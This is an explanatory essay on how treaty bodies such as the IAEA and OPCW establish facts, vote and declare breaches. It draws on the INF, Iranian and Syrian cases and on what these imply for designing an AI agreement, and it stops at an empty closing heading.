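# How Treaty Bodies Decide That a Breach Has Occurred, and What Would Suit an AI Agreement

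## The four steps from suspicion to a declared breach

A treaty body is an organisation that states set up to oversee a treaty they have joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical arms. Smaller bodies do similar work for other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When one member suspects another of cheating, someone has to find out what happened and someone has to declare whether that member broke the treaty. In most of these bodies, different people do these two jobs, under different rules. Anyone drafting an international agreement on artificial intelligence would have to decide who does each.

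A treaty body usually has three organs. The secretariat is a permanent international staff that collects and analyses data and serves no single state. The council, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the OPCW's Executive Council, is a smaller group of member states that acts between full meetings. The conference of the parties is the meeting of all member states and is usually the highest organ.

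Getting from a suspicion to a response takes four steps. The first is to collect data from inspections, sensors, satellites or the state's own declarations. The second is to assess the data and conclude that a particular thing happened, for instance that a plant enriched uranium without declaring it. The third is to declare a breach, which means deciding that the event violated an obligation. The fourth is to choose a response, which can range from a request for corrective action to sanctions or departure from the treaty. Secretariats usually take the first two steps and councils the third. The response may come from the council, the conference, the UN Security Council or individual governments. When a treaty body formally reports a breach to another body, usually the Security Council, diplomats call this a referral.

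The IAEA follows this sequence fairly closely. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Establishing the facts does not always lead to a finding. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–8 came before the Board for failing to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered the breaches very serious but did not find non-compliance, a term for which the IAEA has no agreed definition.

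The word "verification" is often used for more than one of these steps. The glossary in *Verification*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, defines it as covering both determining whether states comply and supplying information that can trigger a compliance process. A treaty can therefore have elaborate verification but give nobody the power to declare a breach.

If an organ votes, its rules must define a majority. A majority of members present and voting means more than half of the yes and no votes cast, so abstentions and absences do not count. A majority of all members means more than half of all seats, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. On a council of 30, a vote of 12 to 8 with 10 abstentions passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Some organs act by consensus instead, adopting a decision if no member formally objects.

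### Where no institution exists

No court or agency has a general power to decide that a state has broken a treaty. Unless the parties have set one up or agreed to go to one, each government forms its own view and acts on it. An arbitral tribunal stated this rule in 1978, in the *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement* between the United States and France. It said that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation" towards other states, unless special treaty obligations provide otherwise, notably through mechanisms inside international organisations.

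The dispute was over whether Pan American Airlines could fly from the American west coast to Paris with a change to a smaller plane in London. France said a 1946 agreement forbade this, and the French authorities refused to let the passengers off in Paris. The United States proposed arbitration, and in the same month issued an order barring French airlines from flying to the west coast via Montreal. The tribunal accepted the order as a lawful countermeasure, which is an act that would normally be illegal but becomes lawful as a reply to the other side's breach, provided it is roughly proportionate.

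The arbitrators warned that a countermeasure invites a further reaction, so a state that takes one should be counting on the other side's good sense and not on its weakness. They also held that countermeasures are no longer justified where legal proceedings form part of an institutional framework that ensures some degree of enforcement. States that build such a framework give up a power they would otherwise keep, and weaker states may gain the most from doing so. Notes to an extract of the award, published as *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), record a later debate in the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codes of international law. Many members from developing countries feared that a right to countermeasures would simply let powerful states put pressure on others, with no real prospect of reciprocity.

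The same default governed a dispute over nuclear missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty provided well for data collection. Each side could watch the other with satellites and other intelligence means, and could inspect the other's sites for 13 years, until 2001. For disputes about compliance, the *INF Treaty Text* (1987) provides only for a Special Verification Commission, which either party could convene to "resolve questions relating to compliance". The commission consisted of two national delegations whose heads took turns in the chair, according to a history of the treaty's inspections on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had no neutral member and neither side could outvote the other, so judgment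 on compliance stayed with national political leaders.

The United States raised concerns with Russia in 2013 and in July 2014 publicly accused it of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. The State Department gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia called the charge baseless and made three of its own: that American missile-defence launchers in Eastern Europe could fire banned cruise missiles, that targets in American missile-defence tests resembled banned missiles, and that armed American drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The commission met in November 2016, for the first time since 2003, and again in December 2017, but neither meeting brought any progress, according to Topychkanov,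 Kile and Davis in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*.

Much of the dispute was about the range of Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which engineers could in principle have determined. The treaty defines a cruise missile's range as the distance it can cover in its standard design before the fuel runs out. Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States had published its name, and maintained that it had flown less than 480 kilometres when fired to its maximum range. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, alleged that Russia had fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permits for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and had then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. He said the two series of tests together had produced a banned weapon. A flight of 480 kilometres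 could not refute this by itself, since an observer would also need to know how much fuel remained, and nobody outside the two governments had the authority to check.

In January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the system. On 2 February, it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The White House (2019) counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings before that decision. Russia suspended the treaty too, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said American breaches went back to 1999, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). When the withdrawal took effect in August, Esper (2019) wrote in *Statement From Secretary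 of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* that "the facts are clear," although Russia had denied them throughout.

Physical evidence of the missile's range became public six years later. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source who said one 9M729 fired at Ukraine flew more than 1,200 kilometres. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis examined images of debris from a Ukrainian village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory and found the parts consistent with the missile. This supports the American account, though the evidence comes from a country at war with Russia and concerns missiles fired long after the disputed tests.

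An article in Trust & Verify (2018), the newsletter of the verification group VERTIC, blamed weaknesses in the treaty's design, particularly the expiry of its verification regime. Continued inspections might have narrowed the dispute over range, but they would not have produced a ruling, because the parties had given nobody the power to make one.

### What "material breach" means

The American case against Russia rested on the term "material breach". Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, defines this as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment" of the treaty's object or purpose. The second kind depends on the importance of the provision, regardless of the scale of the violation.

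If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. The rights are narrower when a treaty has more parties. The other parties may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, either with the offender alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party may suspend its own performance only if the treaty is of a kind in which one material breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are of this kind, since each state gives up its weapons because the others do.

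Article 60 leaves open who decides whether a material breach has occurred, but the convention does contain a procedure. A state that wants to suspend or leave a treaty because of such a breach notifies the other parties and waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they look for a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after 12 months, either may call for conciliation, though the conciliators' report is not binding.

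*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (American Journal of International Law, 2019) documents the two legal routes the United States used in 2019. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty on the ground of material breach, citing customary international law. It withdrew under a clause of the treaty that lets a party leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so withdrawal did not legally require a breach.

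A formal finding by a treaty body gives other parties that want to suspend the treaty or take countermeasures more than the accuser's word to rely on, though it does not replace Article 60. A finding can also require the institution itself to act, as when the IAEA Board must report to the Security Council. Carlson infers from that duty that non-compliance with an IAEA agreement means a material breach, since only a very serious violation would warrant the Security Council's attention. Smaller violations can still have legal consequences, because the law of countermeasures also covers them.

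### Should the fact-finders also judge?

Treaty drafters could give all four steps to one organ, but one reason to divide them is that they require different skills. Reading isotope traces or missile telemetry takes specialists, whom a secretariat can recruit and train. A laboratory may well establish that a state held undeclared nuclear material, but the explanation may be poor training or a misunderstanding as easily as a weapons programme. A chemist has no special authority on how far to trust the state's assurances or whether to involve the Security Council.

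The division also protects the staff. Inspectors need visas, escorts and access to the same sites next year, and a host government has more reason to obstruct people who can declare it in breach than people who can only report what they find. It is also harder for an accused state to call officials partisan if they keep to the facts.

Consent probably matters most to governments. A state may accept a judgment more readily from other states than from international officials, because it has friends among those states and may one day hold a seat on the deciding body. The diplomats who negotiated the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, under which the agency checks a state's nuclear material, wanted protection against findings on trivial matters, so they required the agency's Board to give an accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Enforcement matters too, because only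 governments can impose sanctions, and they have a stronger reason to carry out a measure that a body of states has approved.

However, involving a second organ takes time. It meets on its own schedule, and a state under suspicion can use each meeting to promise an explanation at the next. But the INF dispute lasted nearly six years with no council involved, so even a slow council may be quicker than none.

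Bargaining over the facts is harder to excuse. A government can shield a friendly state without defending what that state did, by questioning the samples, asking for another report or arguing that the evidence falls short. Loose standards make this easier. Carlson grants that the lack of fixed definitions may seem to give the IAEA Board useful flexibility, but warns that inconsistency could damage the credibility of the whole system.

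Votes may also follow alliances. NATO had no role under the INF Treaty, but its statements show how allies can come to support a finding. In July 2018 its members called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". By December, after the United States had stepped up coordination with them, they strongly supported the American finding, although the public still had no verified technical details of the missile. The allies may well have been right, and the Netherlands said it had independent confirmation. But outsiders could not tell how much of the agreement came from loyalty rather than evidence.

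If the secretariat decided whether a breach had occurred, the decision would no longer rest with governments that want to protect their allies. But the pressure would then fall on the secretariat's staff, who depend on those governments for money and access. How serious either problem is depends on the treaty body's rules, and five questions help identify the rules that matter. The INF Treaty, which had no real treaty body, serves as a baseline.

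- Who can start a case? Either party could call a meeting of the commission.
- Who states the facts? Each government stated its own, largely from secret intelligence.
- Who votes, and by what count? Nobody did; the two delegations had to agree.
- Who is shut out of the decision? No one was, so the accused state could block any conclusion against it.
- Who can review the result? Neither government had to defend its conclusion before a third party.

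## The IAEA: inspectors report and the Board of Governors decides by simple majority

The two parties to the INF Treaty had to judge each other, but in the IAEA a Board of Governors decides whether a breach has occurred. One paragraph of the agency's statute, Article XII.C, sets out the full procedure from suspicion to declared breach. The Board has 35 member governments, some chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and the rest elected. The arms control scholar Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, judged that the agency had more experience of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

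### The procedure in the statute

The IAEA's statute makes each step in reporting a breach mandatory. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff and must "thereupon" pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it at once and inform all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The penalties come later and are modest. If the state does not take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off assistance the state receives through the agency and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, where all the agency's members meet, may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. The "reasonable time" applies to these penalties, and nothing in the paragraph allows the Board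 to delay its report to the Security Council while it waits for the state to correct the breach.

The drafters originally expected the agency to work mainly on nuclear projects with its members, which is why the article refers to a "recipient State". Governments later read it as covering every safeguards agreement, as Findlay explains. Article III.B.4 of the statute offers another route to the Security Council. It requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, whether or not the Board has found a breach. Findlay suggests that this could suit a case where suspicions are strong but the evidence is not conclusive.

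### When inspectors cannot rule out diversion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Their agreements with the agency follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to diplomats as INFCIRC/153. Two paragraphs of the template deal with non-compliance, though it does not use that word.

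Paragraph 18 lets the Board call on a state to take an action without delay if the Board decides, based on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for checking that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The Board may do this even if the state has started a formal dispute over the agreement.

Paragraph 19 applies when the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. The Board may then make the reports provided for in Article XII.C. It must first consider how much assurance the existing safeguards have provided and give the state an opportunity to reassure it.

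The double negative in paragraph 19 reduces what the agency has to prove. Suppose inspectors find traces of uranium in a warehouse that a state never declared, and the state gives no credible explanation. If someone has already removed the uranium, inspectors probably cannot prove that it went into a weapon. They do not have to, because the Board can act if they cannot rule that out. Carlson, drawing on a record of the negotiations by American participants, writes that the drafters doubted the agency could ever prove diversion in practice. He also argues that refusing to cooperate can itself be non-compliance, so a state cannot avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out.

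Under the statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under paragraph 19 of the template it "may" report. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, reads the safeguards agreements as giving the agency flexibility over what counts as non-compliance and whether to tell the Security Council. Carlson thinks "may" lets the Board act on suspicion but does not let it stay silent once it has found non-compliance. Carlson has the better textual argument, because the negotiators wanted to preserve the agency's powers under the statute and a template would be an odd place to cancel one of the Board's duties. But Findlay's reading fits how the Board has behaved.

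### How practice left the text

Inspectors used to be the only ones who raised suspicions, but analysts now do so too, using satellite images, public sources and intelligence from member states. The head of the safeguards department, whose post the statute does not mention, decides whether a suspicion is credible enough to take to the Director General. The decision can be close. In North Korea's case, the inspectors' first findings differed from the amount of nuclear material it had reported by 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically count as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, thought the Director General should know anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and probably had more undeclared material. According to Findlay, the staff informed the Director General only after considerable debate.

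The Director General may summon an ambassador, visit the state's capital or try to settle a matter before the Board hears of it. In Romania's case the Director General gave only an oral report, because the problem was already resolved. Quiet settlement spares a state embarrassment over an honest mistake, and the agency embarrassment if its staff are wrong. It also gives one official a lot of influence over which cases reach the Board.

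The agency's glossary describes non-compliance as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement, but *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) points out that the glossary has no legal status. Without an agreed definition, people can disagree even on the number of past cases. By 2015 the secretariat had reported eight states to the Board for violating their agreements. The Board had declared six of them non-compliant (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), but not South Korea or Egypt.

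In 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had to decide whether to call Iran's concealment of nuclear activities "non-compliance". In every earlier case the Director General had used that term for the violation and the Board had followed. The Bush administration pressed him to use it again, expecting that Iran's case would then go to the Security Council under the statute. France, Germany and Britain were seeking a settlement with Iran and did not want a finding yet. The agency's legal office advised ElBaradei that he could choose whether and when to report non-compliance, and whether to use the term. It also concluded that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" all meant the same thing. In his report of 10 November 2003 he wrote of "breaches", and the Board copied his language.

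The advice is hard to reconcile with the statute. The duty to report covers "any" non-compliance, so if a breach is the same as non-compliance, the milder word should not have changed the consequences. In practice it did, because governments treated the word "non-compliance" as the trigger. Findlay still defends the choice, since it leaves the Board responsible for declaring a breach and helps the secretariat keep its reputation for neutrality. The habit seems to have lasted. In his September 2026 report on Iran, in a passage that Western governments quoted to the Board, Director General Rafael Grossi called the agency's lack of access a matter of "compliance" with the safeguards agreement.

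The Board has also interpreted its own duty to report loosely. It told the Security Council about Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", which Findlay takes as a signal that the Council should do nothing, and the Council did nothing. Governors may hesitate to report because they doubt the evidence, want to give a fellow member time, or prefer to keep control of a case when one of the Council's five permanent members could veto action on it. Reporting does not end the Board's role, and the agency continues inspecting whether or not the Council acts.

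### How the Board votes

The Board first seeks consensus, a practice diplomats call the "spirit of Vienna", and votes if that fails. Under Article VI.E of the statute, each member has one vote, and most decisions, including a finding that a state has breached its nuclear obligations, need a majority of those present and voting. Setting the size of the agency's budget needs two-thirds. Two-thirds of all members, or 24 of the 35, must be present.

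Under the statute, a Board member can vote even if it is the accused state or has a stake in the result. A member loses its vote if it owes at least two years' contributions, unless the General Conference excuses it. Paraguay and Venezuela missed the June 2025 vote on Iran because of unpaid contributions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) records that Venezuela could not take part a year later either.

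The table gives the commonly cited counts for the votes from 1993 to 2011, followed by the four votes on Iran since June 2025.

| Date | Decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea: finding and referral | 28 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| September 2005 | Iran: finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2006 | Iran: referral | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| June 2011 | Syria: finding and referral | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
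| June 2025 | Iran: finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Iran: demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Iran: renewed demand, recalling the finding | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Iran: referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The counting rule decided at least one of these cases. The finding against Syria got 17 votes, so it would have failed if the rule had required a majority of all 35 members, which is 18. The 2025 finding against Iran would still have passed, with one vote to spare. Since abstentions do not count, a government can let a finding through by abstaining, without defending it to the accused state or its own allies.

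Findlay saw the falling support for findings up to 2011 as stark evidence that the Board was becoming more political. Later votes make the trend look less steady, as support for action on Iran rose from 19 votes in June 2025 to 23 in September 2026. Findlay has also offered other explanations for the abstentions, including more complicated cases and ambiguous data. The votes alone cannot show whether a governor doubts the evidence or is protecting a friendly state.

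### Iran from 2019 to 2026

From 2019 the agency pressed Iran to explain man-made uranium particles found at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that had given inspectors wider access. The Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. In November 2022 it used the "essential and urgent" wording of paragraph 18 (IAEA 2023), and it did so again in 2024. Iran maintained that it had declared everything its agreement required.

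By mid-2025 Grossi had concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency linked the sites to an undeclared programme that had run until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018 and then removed it. The agency could not tell where the items had gone, or whether the nuclear material from the three sites was still outside safeguards.

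The Board took almost fifteen months to go from a finding to a referral:

- **12 June 2025:** The Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso against, as Brezar and Liboreiro, in *UN nuclear watchdog finds Iran in non-compliance with its obligations*, reported. It left the timing of the report to the Security Council for later.
- **13 June 2025:** Israel began bombing Iran, including its nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes.
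- **September 2025:** The Board again put off the report. On 28 September, by the Board's account, earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran came back into force, although Russia and China rejected their return.
- **20 November 2025:** The Board demanded information on Iran's enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections at the bombed sites would resume, according to Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.
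- **February and March 2026:** A new war broke out on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In March the Board postponed the report once more.
- **10 June 2026:** The Board recalled its finding and declared itself ready to address the report, but did not send it.
- **9 September 2026:** The Board asked Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council and General Assembly. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

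In its 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board used all three legal routes. It found non-compliance under Article XII.C and an inability to exclude diversion under paragraph 19. It also found that the case raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4. It described the report to the UN as "required" by the statute and "provided for" in the safeguards agreement, which preserved the difference between the statute's "shall" and the agreement's "may". Yet it set no date for the report, so Murphy (2026) could write in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that reporting the breach "required another resolution".

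That was the Board's choice, since it had made a finding and a referral in the same resolution for North Korea and Syria. It had separated the two steps once before, for Iran in 2005 and 2006, but by less than five months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the 2026 referral, acknowledged that the duty to report was mandatory and that the Board had repeatedly deferred it. They explained in their statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), that governors had wanted to give Iran time to change course, and that the extra time had not improved its cooperation. The two wars make this a poor test of whether giving a state more time works. But the episode does show that the word "shall" has little force when no other organ can make the Board act.

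The referral itself changed little. It imposed no new sanctions, and Grossi's reports on Iran were already going to the Security Council under the restored resolutions. After the 2006 referral, the Council had ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when Iran refused. This time Russia and China opposed the referral and could veto any new measure. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), published in October, called Council action unlikely.

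### What the finding established

In June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to give the agency full and timely cooperation over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that the agency could not rule out diversion to weapons. It did not find that diversion had happened or that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme in 2025.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram". He is right that the agency had not proved diversion, but the Board had relied on Iran's refusal to cooperate, and the negotiators wrote paragraph 19 for cases in which diversion cannot be proved. He also objected that the Board had closed the file in December 2015. The Board did end its consideration of Iran's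 alleged past work on weapons then, but according to Findlay it did not declare every issue resolved. The 2025 finding concerned Iran's conduct since 2019.

Najafi's other, stronger argument was that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites materially impossible. He cited the treaty law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances. This argument cannot excuse failures before June 2025, but it is relevant to the Board's later complaints about missing access, especially as the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. The standard safeguards agreement has a procedure for such situations, under which the state and the agency promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. According to Carlson, nobody had used it as of 2022. Iran could not take the Board's finding to arbitration, because the agreement excludes such findings. The governments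 that judged Iran's argument included the United States, which had bombed the sites and co-sponsored the resolution.

The timing of the 2025 vote caused the sharpest dispute. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its attack to the resolution and used it as a justification for war. The finding could not justify an attack. The Board had endorsed the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, and Article XII.C allows it to go no further than withdrawing assistance and suspending membership rights. Only the Security Council can authorise force against a state for such a breach.

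Iran also accused Grossi of partiality. Alvira replies that this confuses the secretariat's technical work with the Board's political decision. The distinction is sound, but it gives inspectors limited protection from such accusations, because the Board based its finding on Grossi's report and cited it throughout. Before the strikes, the agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. When the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, inspectors could not establish how much of it was left.

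## The OPCW: a secretariat team that names the perpetrator and a council that acts on it

When the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 23 of its 35 members voted in favour. The same share would have fallen just short at the OPCW, whose 41-member Executive Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members. A measure therefore needs 28 votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Even so, the OPCW has taken one member, Syria, through every step from suspicion to penalty and back. Its staff also named who had carried out an attack, which the IAEA's inspectors had not been asked to do.

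### The rules in Articles VIII and XII

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* gives ten Council seats to Western European and other states, nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Eastern Europe. One more seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Members serve for two years, and 16 of the seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. The same two-thirds rule applies to nearly all matters of substance, but stopping a short-notice "challenge" inspection requires three-quarters of the Council.

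The Conference, which is open to all 193 members, counts votes differently. If members cannot reach consensus, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and seeks a compromise in that time. If that fails, the Conference decides by two-thirds of those present and voting, so a decision can pass with the support of well under half the membership.

The secretariat must tell the Council about any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over compliance that it could not resolve with the state concerned. The Council consults that state and can ask it to correct the problem by a set date. It can also inform all members, or take the case to the Conference with recommendations.

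Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the penalties. If a state misses the Executive Council's deadline, the Conference may suspend the state's rights on the Council's recommendation. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures to the members. The Conference must bring cases of particular gravity to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and the Executive Council must do so directly if a case is also urgent. Neither the Conference nor the Executive Council can expel a member.

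Under these rules, a state can lose its rights without a formal verdict that it broke the treaty. The Conference may act once the state has failed to do what the Council asked about "a situation raising problems with regard to its compliance". It is much easier to establish whether a state filed a declaration by a certain day than who dropped a bomb, which governments may argue over for years. The accused state also keeps its vote, and Syria voted against its own suspension in 2021.

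UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) describes the treaty as dividing responsibilities clearly among its organs. But the treaty did not expressly make any of them responsible for identifying who had used a chemical weapon.

### How the secretariat got the power to name perpetrators

Syria joined the convention in September 2013 and agreed to give up its chemical weapons, but reports of attacks continued. An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether attacks had taken place, but it had no authority to say who was responsible.

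In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's vote, set up a body that could attribute chemical attacks, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism. It blamed Syria's government for four of the six incidents it investigated and the armed group Islamic State for the other two, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program*. One of the four was a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the chemical weapons blog The Trench, recounts that Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate that November, after the mechanism had blamed Syria for the attack. The Fact-Finding Mission went on confirming attacks, but no international body had the task of attributing them.

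Eleven governments then asked for a special session of the Conference, which can be held only if a third of the members support the request. The session opened on 26 June 2018 and considered a British draft decision. Opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Russia and China dropped their own draft in favour of one from Burundi. The British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, and Burundi then withdrew its draft.

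The OPCW's decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It applied to attacks where the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint mechanism had not already reported. The secretariat could choose which of these attacks to investigate, without waiting for a government to accuse Syria or for the Council to approve each case.

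### The objections to attribution

Russia called the decision unlawful. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, so members would have to amend the treaty to create one. It added that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that attribution is a major element of that power. China also considers that attribution goes beyond the convention.

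The first argument has some merit. Even the Arms Control Association, which supported the new team, concedes that attribution lay outside the OPCW's original remit. The case for the decision rests on broader provisions. The Conference may decide on any question related to the convention, and the secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The convention's annex on verification already required investigators of an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. None of these provisions mentions perpetrators, so the power to name them has to be inferred, but the inference is fair. Under the convention, the Council and the Conference are meant to send the gravest cases to the UN with "relevant information and conclusions". It is hard to see what they could conclude about a chemical attack if nobody was allowed to investigate who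 carried it out.

Russia's second argument is weaker, because naming a perpetrator does not coerce anyone. The OPCW's own penalty, the suspension of rights, comes from Article XII and does not depend on the Security Council. Sanders-Zakre (2018) reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* that Russian vetoes had already blocked several attempts to restore attribution through the Security Council, although Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called agreement there "the only legitimate way" to do it. Accepting Russia's argument would have let Syria's main ally decide whether anyone could investigate Syria.

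The Russian ministry also complained about the vote, accusing the sponsors of imposing the decision on the session and deepening a split in the organisation. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page describes the council as generally guided by consensus, but the treaty plainly allows a vote when consensus fails, and a strict consensus rule would have let Syria block any action against itself.

Voting also had drawbacks, however. The members kept voting on Syria, and a treaty review conference later in 2018 ended without an agreed report, partly because of that dispute. The Trench warns that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America may become reluctant to take sides if they see these votes as a contest between East and West.

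### How the team worked

The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. By then, the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed 39 incidents of use or likely use. The joint mechanism had attributed six of them, which left 33. The team ranked these by the number of casualties, the quality of the existing evidence and the type of chemical, and drew up a provisional list of nine. It started with three attacks on the town of Ltamenah, on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017.

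In its first report, the team defined a perpetrator as any person, group or government directly or indirectly involved in an attack (OPCW, 2020). The team would name a perpetrator only if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person, group or government was involved. This standard requires enough reliable information, consistent with the other information available, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe it. Judges at the International Criminal Court apply a similar test when they issue an arrest warrant, though they need far stronger proof to convict.

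Syria refused to recognise the team or let it in, so the team worked from outside. It could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. It interviewed 20 people, received help from 16 member states, and used satellite images, videos, weather records and laboratory tests. It decided not to count Syria's refusal to cooperate as evidence against Syria.

The team also tested rival explanations, including the Syrian government's claim that its enemies had staged attacks to discredit it. The attack of 30 March shows how it did this:

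- **The aircraft:** Flight information placed a Syrian Su-22 bomber in the air at the right time. It left Shayrat airbase at 5:36 and was back at 6:03, and witnesses put the attack at about 6:00. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in that area.
- **The crater:** It was too small for an ordinary bomb full of explosive. The team acknowledged that, taken alone, the crater could also have come from a staged explosion on the ground.
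- **The fragments:** Specialists judged several to be more than likely from an M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria built. The fuse showed signs of having worked normally on impact, which made staging with an added charge unlikely.
- **The chemistry:** Two filling plugs from the bomb were still sealed, and technicians had great difficulty opening them. Traces inside matched the way Syria made sarin, a nerve agent. It was extremely unlikely that someone had put the chemicals there afterwards.

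The match was possible partly because Syria had given up its declared stockpile. OPCW laboratories had kept samples of it for comparison (Masterson, 2020, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*). An organisation that collects reference material while a state is cooperating can still use it after the state stops cooperating.

The team concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on 24 and 30 March and chlorine on Ltamenah's hospital on 25 March, affecting at least 106 people in all. It believed that such operations happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but could not establish who had given the orders.

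Syria rejected the report "in form and in substance", and Russia and Iran questioned its reliability (McLeish, *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*). Russia had already publicised a former inspector's criticisms of a secretariat report on another attack, at Douma. The team had announced in advance that its standard of proof would be "reasonable grounds to believe", but according to a critique published as a document of the United Nations (2020), that phrase showed that the investigators had failed to reach a firm conclusion. The team went further than the standard required, stating that it could find no other plausible explanation for the evidence as a whole.

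### Where the facts ended and the judgment began

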